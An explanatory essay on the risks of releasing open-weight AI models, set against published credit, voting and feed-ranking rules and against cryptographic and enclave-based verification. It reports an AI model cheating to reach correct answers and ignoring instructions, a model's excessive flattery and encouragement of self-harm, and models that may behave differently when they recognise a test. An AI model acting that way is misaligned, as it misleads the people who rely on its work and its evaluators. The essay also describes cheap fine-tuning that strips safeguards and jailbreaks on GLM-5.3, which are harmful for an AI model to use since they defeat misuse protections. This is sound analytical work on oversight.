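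So an auditor might measure a strange habit, like the goblins in OpenAI's models, without being able to trace it to a reward. The auditor might also be unable to tell where a model's abilities came from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and replicate their abilities. Evidence of that kind presumably comes from the American companies' account records rather than the Chinese weights, which were already public but come with no list of sources.

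### Practising on a copy of the examiner

Unlimited private trials also help people whom a model judges. Suppose an employer scores application letters with an open-weight model and interviews everyone who gets at least 70. If one applicant's letter is reworded without changing any facts, its score varies along a bell curve with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 3. The applicant needs a version that scores at least 8 points above average, which is very unlikely in a single attempt. But an applicant with a copy of the model can have a program write many versions, score them all privately and submit the best.

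| Versions tried at home | Chance that at least one scores 70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Real applicants rarely have an exact copy of the employer's system. They would have to know which model the employer uses and what instructions it gives the model, and companies often customise the weights. A similar model may still help applicants practise, because attacks developed on one model often work on another. But when the employer doesn't disclose its system, an applicant can practise on the wrong copy, pass at home and then fail the employer's test.

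Practicing against a public model can improve the work, not just the score. A student might use the grading model to find and fix a gap in an essay's argument, or might just add long words because the model scores them highly. An auditor who knows which model an employer uses can also run it as often as needed, scoring a thousand pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name to see whether the name changes the score.

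### What the developer gives up

Developers of hosted models usually add filters, watch for misuse and ban customers who break the rules. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off filters that come with the weights. They add that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious.

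People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

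Casper, O'Brien and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how hard it is to recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025, outsiders noticed that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone switch.

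### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers used to assess an open-weight model mainly by checking how often it refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what the model will do after someone has altered it. So before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train such a model further but couldn't build one from scratch. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. Then they trained it for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking, on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They compared the results mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

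In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking results were weaker. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model mostly failed because of mundane problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good approach too early, and further training on hacking did little to fix them.

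According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI released the original model.

These tests were better than the usual refusal checks, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and its simulated attacker used fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what a malicious user could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

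A bigger worry is that small increases in risk can add up if every developer reasons this way. If each new model scores 3 points above the best open-weight model already available, each release adds little risk, but ten such releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

### GLM-5.3 and the evidence from 2026

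The hacking results went out of date within a year. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's testers, gives a similar finding for narrow hacking tasks.

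Its successor, GLM-5.3, was a larger step. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation.

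In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model can build complete software exploits by itself, which no model could do before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against the Claude models with safeguards.

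Independent results are valuable because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. It also cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), which is a reason to be cautious about its highest scores.

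Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October that may be the most worrying. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000. Firefox's makers publish the corrected code before users receive the update, so attackers can use the fix to find the flaw while users are still exposed.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so the case is evidence against publishing weights only if the attacker needed a private or altered copy.

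### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

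The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as the names of pathogens. This cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then read the rest and decided which were really about the forbidden subjects. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones.

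O'Brien and colleagues checked what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that never shows the model the options side by side.

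On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they were about as good as the unfiltered model at everything else. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had mostly failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading safeguard of the older kind.

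Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two AI chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs roughly $100, and OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had millions of dollars. The experiment stopped at ten thousand steps, so it doesn't show how many more the filtered models would have withstood.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who already has the passage may not need the model much. That is reasonable if the passage states a simple fact, but less so if it describes a long procedure that a novice can't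 follow.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this reduced the model's knowledge of biology. The two results may not conflict, because a model can learn a lot from half of a large dataset. But OpenAI didn't publish the data, so outsiders who have the weights can't check what was left in. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers often don't document even how much data they filtered.

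Their 2026 review still treats resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem. The most promising safeguard for open weights is filtering the training data, which seems to work for removing a whole field of science but not a general tendency such as rudeness. Nobody knows whether it can work for hacking, the ability that caused the most alarm in 2026. It is poorly suited to hacking because a model that has never read about software flaws can't exploit or repair them, and customers want a model that writes secure code.

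### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time. If open-weight models trail by six months, companies with access to the best closed models have six months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the test. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking, it was about four months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For hacking alone, it put the gap at six to seven months in October.

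*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests that some of these figures are too low. It found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Contamination could produce this pattern even if no developer cheated, because weaker models gain more from the same leaked questions. Developers of open-weight models may also focus their training more on public tests, the ones customers see.

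The House report says that people can no longer assume a safe six-month lag in critical areas, particularly hacking. Its main example is GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says reached a level comparable to Mythos Preview about five months later. That is close to Epoch's six to seven months, given how rough these measurements are, so the disagreement is more about whether such a lag is safe than how long it is.

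### The dispute over added risk

Most people on both sides of the debate over open-weight models accept that someone will misuse them. They disagree about marginal risk, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. GLM-5.3 let criminals do a good deal more than earlier open-weight models had. It added no new ability compared with Mythos Preview, but criminals couldn't get Mythos Preview.

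Supporters of open release can cite the gpt-oss tests, where the model's weights gave attackers little they couldn't already download. They can also point out that open weights help defenders, since a hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers to search for flaws, without sending its code to another company or needing that company's permission. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the added risk comes mainly from well-funded attackers. This is less reassuring given the House report's estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars of computing.

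Opponents rely mostly on the 2026 evidence about hacking. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells closed models and gains if customers become wary of free ones, but the tests by CAISI and Irregular lend his warning some support.

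The evidence suggests that how much danger public weights add depends on the ability in question. Publishing gpt-oss in 2025 probably added little danger, while publishing GLM-5.3 probably added more. However, nobody has measured how much of the damage from real attacks depends on open weights, or how much damage defenders have prevented with them.

Timing may matter as much as the decision to publish. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai's partners had two weeks. If Z.ai had waited a few more months, it would have lost some customers, but many more people could have installed repairs. In its November framework with Concordia AI, Z.ai accepts that developers should be more cautious about dangerous abilities in open-weight models than in closed ones, because they can't control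 the weights after release.

The House committees were worried about dependence on China as well as about hacking. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

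Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Hosting a model in the United States doesn't rule out behaviour that a developer trained into the weights. Companies can look for such behaviour because they have the weights, but the planted habits in AuditBench show how easily an audit can miss it.

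*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a record of which models each product contains. The committees also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. That would reduce the dependence on China, but it wouldn't address their warning about hacking, because anyone could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model just as cheaply.

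## How does releasing weights differ from publishing other governed procedures?

Anyone who has a copy of a model without its safeguards can keep using it whatever the developer does next, whereas a leaked lending rule only helps people get loans from one bank. People call both kinds of disclosure transparency, and some argue that if borrowers may know how a bank judges them, the public should be able to see a model's weights.

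A governed procedure is a rule or process that an institution applies to others and must answer for, such as a lending rule. Credit scores, election software and the code behind the social network X show what happens when institutions publish such procedures.

### Credit scores

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, publishes roughly how much each of five factors counts toward the score but keeps the formula secret. Payment history makes up 35%, amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, new credit 10% and the mix of credit types 10%.

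A borrower can learn from the shares that paying on time matters more than anything else, but not how many points a late payment takes off. The shares also vary from one borrower to another. Borrowers can check the inputs, because American law lets them see their credit reports and dispute mistakes. But nobody can use five percentages to recalculate a score or test whether the formula is fair.

Some borrowers game their credit scores. They may pay off a card just before the bank reports the balance, so that they seem to owe less than they usually do. Others pay a stranger with a good record to add them to a credit card as an "authorised user", which puts the stranger's history on their own report. In 2007 FICO said its next version would ignore authorised users. It reversed that decision the following year because many authorised users are spouses and children who legitimately share an account,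 and said it had found a way to detect the paid arrangements.

Neither trick depends on the published percentages, so publishing them probably led to little extra gaming. FICO can also change the formula, though lenders are slow to adopt new versions. In the early 2020s, American mortgage lenders still used versions more than fifteen years old.

### Election software

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of an online voting system it hoped more Swiss cantons would use. The system shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can tell who cast which, and produces a mathematical proof that the shuffle left the votes unchanged.

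Within weeks, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that whoever ran the shuffle could swap votes and still produce a valid proof. They then found a second flaw in a part that some cantons already used, and Swiss Post withdrew the system before the votes that May. The Swiss authorities found no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

Publication caused a problem in New South Wales, Australia, which was collecting votes for a state election on a system from the same supplier. That system contained the first flaw, so the state had to arrange a patch while people were voting. A hostile reader could have found the flaw too and kept quiet about it.

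Anyone can run published election software at home, but only to count pretend votes. Readers can't confirm that the election server runs the same code. This matters less if the proof of the count is sound, because an auditor can check it no matter which software produced it.

### X's recommendation code

X, then called Twitter, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on March 31, 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the ranking rule wasn't in the code. Learned models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a number of points and adds up the results:

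score = p(like) × points for a like + p(reply) × points for a reply + …

Twitter withheld the models and their training data to protect users' privacy, according to Narayanan. It published the points separately because it adjusts them too often to keep them in the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) recounts figures showing that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, the like adds 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.27.

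Readers did learn something important from the code, which was that Twitter boosted paying subscribers' posts. It multiplied the posts' scores by 4 for the subscribers' followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan cautions that doubling a post's score might more than double its audience or increase it by much less, and that only the company could find out.

Bekavac and Mayer audited the version from September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision back from the finished feed through the code until they reached its source or something X had not published. They found 13 missing pieces, including the ranking models, the definitions of labels such as "spam" that X's language model Grok attaches to posts, and the real values of the points, which were all zero in the public code. A subscriber's status still went into the ranking model, but nobody outside X could tell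 whether it helped.

The release also contained code from 2023 that the feed no longer used. This code referred to 36 settings that X had since removed, so a reader who didn't check which code was still in use could easily have mistaken abandoned practices for current ones.

X published a rewritten version in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this version left out the points "for security reasons". It also relied more on a learned model, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that biases once visible in the source code are now hidden inside that model.

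In May, X (2026) added a version of the process that outsiders could run from start to finish. In August it also published the points, and an executive said that people could run the ranker outside the company (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). This fills one of the largest gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found, although they didn't study the newer code.

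Outsiders still can't confirm for themselves that X runs what it publishes. In July Musk promised to invite third parties to check this once X had reviewed its code for security flaws, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports.

### Did people game X's code?

People tried to game Twitter's ranking, but it is harder to show that publishing the code helped them. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes groups of accounts that blocked, muted and reported a target together in March and April 2023 to lower its reputation score. Twitter released the code on the last day of March, so some of the attackers probably didn't need it. Twitter disputed that this was a flaw, since it had deliberately let blocking and muting affect the ranking.

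After X's January 2026 release, users posted long threads of advice on reaching more people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that they couldn't have learned any of it from what X had published. The August release gave users more information they could use. Four days later, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice about how to work within the system.

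X has kept changing the rules since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by December, compared with 0.708 points for a like. X also added a label for posts that fish for replies, meant to cancel the points those replies would earn. Mick couldn't confirm that the label was taking effect because one switch isn't in the public code. This is one user's reading, but it fits Narayanan's 2023 argument that platforms could respond to gaming by detecting it and adjusting their algorithms. When X changes the points, the new values apply to everyone at once, including people who have memorised the old ones.

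### Source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

The gaps in X's releases illustrate the argument in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision was fair.

Publishing source code often isn't enough, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. When a system learns its rule from data, the code shows only how it learns. A person who has read the rule also can't tell whether the institution followed it in their case.

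Kroll and colleagues use the example of the lottery that the US State Department runs to award some immigration visas. In 2011 the department cancelled the results because a programming error had picked most of the winners from the first two days of entries. About 22,000 people had already learned they were selected. Reading the code might have exposed that error, but it wouldn't show whether an official had rerun a correct program until a friend won.

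An institution often doesn't need to disclose its source code, because it can commit to its choices in advance and prove later that it kept to them. To make a cryptographic commitment, the institution publishes a short fingerprint calculated from a secret. Nobody can work out the secret from the fingerprint, and the institution can't later produce a different secret that matches it.

Suppose a lottery has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9:

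1. The agency fixes the list of entries, picks a secret number, say 7, and publishes a fingerprint of it. (It adds a long random string to the secret first, or anyone could try all ten numbers and see which one matched.)
2. Somebody rolls a ten-sided die in public and gets 5.
3. The agency adds the two numbers and keeps the last digit. Since 7 + 5 = 12, entry 2 wins.
4. The agency reveals the 7 and the random string, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

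The agency chose its number before the roll, and the person with the die didn't know the agency's number, so neither could pick the winner alone. If the agency reruns the lottery to get a different result, everyone can see that it did. Publishing the source code of an ordinary lottery program would not give entrants this assurance.

Such methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the institution applied the rules it had announced, and applied them consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may still be bad. A lender could commit to a discriminatory rule and apply it to every applicant.

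### How far does this apply to learned weights?

Publishing weights isn't necessary for accountability either, since a developer can let auditors examine them in private. Whether publication is sufficient is more complicated, because weights contain the decision rule, which Kroll and colleagues found missing from the source code of learned systems. Someone who has the weights, the code and the settings can run the rule on any input. For example, if a hiring model were published, an applicant could find out what score a letter should get.

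The applicant still wouldn't know why the letter got that score, or whether the employer had used those weights. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, because people can study a system's purpose, inputs and results even when its mechanism is obscure. This is convincing for a loan model, which has one job and takes a limited set of inputs, but less so for a general-purpose language model, which people use for thousands of jobs and which accepts any text.

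Commitments work well for weights because a file of several hundred gigabytes has a 64-character fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. If Chatbot Arena had required fingerprints, its organisers could have seen on the day of release that Meta's public Llama 4 Maverick was not the model they had ranked. It is harder to prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights.

Two parts of the argument apply less well to model weights. Kroll and colleagues want institutions to design software so that they can prove it has certain properties, such as ignoring race in credit decisions. A programmer can state that rule exactly and may be able to prove that a program obeys it, but nobody can state "never helps anyone build a weapon" that precisely, let alone prove that a model made of billions of learned numbers obeys it.

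Commitments also bind only the institution that makes them. That is enough for the visa lottery, because only the State Department can issue visas. But once a model's weights are public, thousands of people outside the developer can run it, and the developer's commitments don't bind them.

### Six differences

The table compares the three published procedures with open weights.

| | FICO's factor shares | Swiss Post's voting code | X's code since August 2026 | Open weights |
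|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reader get information or a working tool? | Information | Both, but the tool is of little use outside an election | Both; outsiders can run the ranker | A working tool, with little information about how the developer made it |
| Can a person read the rule? | Only in outline | Yes, with expertise | The points, yes; the learned models, no | No, though researchers can test and probe it |
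| Can the institution undo publication? | No, but a new formula makes the old information less useful | No, but it can fix or withdraw the system | No, but new points replace the old ones | No, and old copies keep all their abilities |
| Can it revise the rule for everyone? | Yes, though lenders switch slowly | Yes | Yes, at once | Only on its own servers |
| Can anyone prove that the published version is the one in use? | No | Not from the code, but a sound proof lets auditors check the count | Outsiders can't | People who run their own copy know what they are running; customers of a hosted service don't |
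| Who bears the harm of misuse? | Lenders, and borrowers who pay higher rates as a result | Voters | Users who lose reach or see more spam | Potentially anyone, including people who have never used the model |

The first row doesn't cleanly separate weights from the rest, because election software is a working tool too. The important difference is whether the tool is useful for anything besides the institution's own decisions. X's ranker might help a spammer test posts before publishing them, but it can't do much else. Anyone who has a capable language model can use it to write software, explain chemistry or search for security flaws.

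Publishing a rule therefore mainly exposes the institution's own measure to gaming. If everybody knew FICO's formula, its scores would probably predict repayment less well until FICO changed it. Releasing weights creates the same problem when someone uses the model as a judge, as with the job applicant who practises on a copy. But it also gives people a capability, which nobody can take back by improving a measure. A lender that loses money to gaming can raise its cut-off, whereas after the release of a model that is good at hacking, every hospital and bank that runs vulnerable software has to defend itself.

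The incentives to respond to gaming also differ. FICO would lose business if its scores stopped predicting repayment, and X would lose users if spam filled the feed, so both have reason to look for gaming and respond to it. The developer of an open-weight model bears almost none of the losses from a break-in at a bank on another continent, and may never hear that its model played a part. Those who publish other procedures don't always bear the harm from gaming either. Gaming the heart-transplant rules harms patients further down the list, and taxpayers can end up paying for a bad stress test. But in both cases a regulator can change the rule for everyone.

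The differentiated disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend is also harder to apply to weights. Auditors, rivals and criminals all get the same file when weights are public, so a developer that wants only auditors to have the weights has to give auditors private access.

Neither side of the debate can therefore rely fully on older arguments about transparency. Evidence that people rarely game published lending rules doesn't show that it is safe to publish a model's weights. A developer may keep its weights secret because criminals might use them, but that is no reason to hide its evaluation criteria, which can't be used to hack anything.

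### Aren't weights like open-source software or published science?

Supporters of open weights can reply that societies already publish powerful software and dangerous knowledge, and have benefited from doing so. Nobody can take back a published physics paper or a popular free program either. Özcan and colleagues note that open-source licences generally don't restrict what people use the software for. They cite an estimate that such software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but caution that there is little direct evidence yet about the most advanced open-weight models.

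The comparison with science holds for research that uses models. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models, partly so that others can repeat their findings.

Releasing open-source software sometimes gives people a capability as well. Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, has been available free since 2003, and both security testers and criminals use it. Most experts think defenders are better off with it. But Metasploit mainly contains attacks on known flaws, so a company can protect itself by installing the fixes, whereas GLM-5.3 can build new attacks itself.

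Releasing weights differs most from releasing open-source software in how flaws are repaired. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, a programmer can read the code, correct it and send the new version to everyone, and most users install it because the flaw endangers them. Users can't correct weights by reading them, so a repair usually means more training. More importantly, a person who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them back. The usual defence of open software, that many readers find and fix its flaws, assumes that the people running it want them fixed.

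In this respect, releasing weights is closer to releasing a finished program without its source code, except that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. The term "open source" fits a fully open model such as Olmo 3 much better.

A paper on a virus or a software flaw gives a skilled reader information, but the reader still has to turn it into something that works. A model whose weights are released can do part of that work, and the share is growing. The difference is one of degree, since the largest models need expensive hardware and even a good one can't do laboratory work by itself.

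Scientists also make exceptions for dangerous results. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and it approved publication of revised papers the following spring. The European Union's exemption for open-source AI models similarly excludes those that pose systemic risk. A developer who appeals to the tradition of open science should therefore expect to be asked before release what the model can do, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards.

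## Can a developer prove what it did without publishing it?

Auditors who examine a developer's weights in private have to trust that they are seeing the real model and records. The public, in turn, has to trust the auditors, as it does with the METR staff inside Anthropic. A developer can replace part of this trust with evidence by running its model and an evaluator's private test together in locked hardware, committing to training records that a verifier later spot-checks, or attaching a mathematical proof to the model's answers.

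### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A developer that hosts its own model can read an evaluator's questions. Even if it promises not to keep them, an engineer may accidentally add old server logs to the next model's training data. If the developer gives the evaluator the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

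Researchers have proposed that the developer and the auditor both put their secrets into a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use and can prove which software is running. The researchers tested a Google model, and they include employees of Google and of the organisations that ran the test.

The manufacturer of an enclave chip burns secret numbers into it, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company that owns the machine therefore can't read the data, even by inspecting the memory directly.

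Encryption alone wouldn't protect the evaluator if the software inside the enclave sent the questions to the developer. So the chip also produces a signed record of that software, called an attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the testing program, the layer below calculates its hash, a fingerprint like those that can identify a file of weights. The chip signs the hashes, and the evaluator compares them with the ones it expects. To make sure the record is new, the evaluator sends a random number that must appear in it.

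A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. The source code therefore has to be open to inspection, and everyone who builds the program from that code has to get the same hash. If someone has swapped the program, one honest person can expose it by building the program from the source code and publishing the mismatched hashes.

A double-blind evaluation then goes as follows:

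1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
4. Over encrypted connections, the developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
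5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results to one or both parties, and then shuts down.

Reviewing the code is awkward because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the developer combined them.

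### The Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, using one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

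A 2024 trial used GPT-2, whose weights are public, and five rows of test data. The Gemini pilot seems to have been the first to protect one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

The stated overhead is less than 5% extra computing, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's earlier work on the chip and was not measured in the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, so computing was not the main difficulty.

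The participants still had to trust several parties, including the chip makers. If a chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, attestations become worthless. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adds that enclaves remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing.

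The design also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so it had the most to gain from seeing the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would do better to insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result.

The software was the weakest part. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the builds of Google's enclave operating system because the builds use private signing keys. Google also couldn't easily rewrite Gemini's code to use only open-source components, so some of the code was neither open to inspection nor covered by the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. There is no sign that the hidden code copied any questions, but the approved list was meant to rule that out and couldn't do so for this code.

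The pilot therefore protected well against accidental leaks, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. This protection is still useful because evaluators can reuse their questions on the next model if the questions stay secret.

A model running in an enclave still sees the test questions, so if it recognises them as a test, it can behave differently. The pilot also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step.

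### Committing to training data

Double-blind evaluation keeps test items out of future training data, but it can't show what data a model has already been trained on. To find that out, an auditor needs training records and some reason to believe they are accurate.

A developer can start by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its training data, usually a hash, as the lottery agency did with its secret number. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a version that uses a hash tree. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs it. If the set has about a million documents, the developer can prove that one of them belongs to it by revealing that document and 20 hashes, without disclosing the other documents.

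But a developer could commit to a clean encyclopedia and train on something else. To catch this, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the commitment to the weights:

1. The developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number into a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
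2. The developer trains the model as usual and saves checkpoints. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. A verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match it.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment.
5. The verifier repeats the training for suspicious segments and some random ones, then compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint. Tiny differences between runs are normal, so the verifier allows a small margin.

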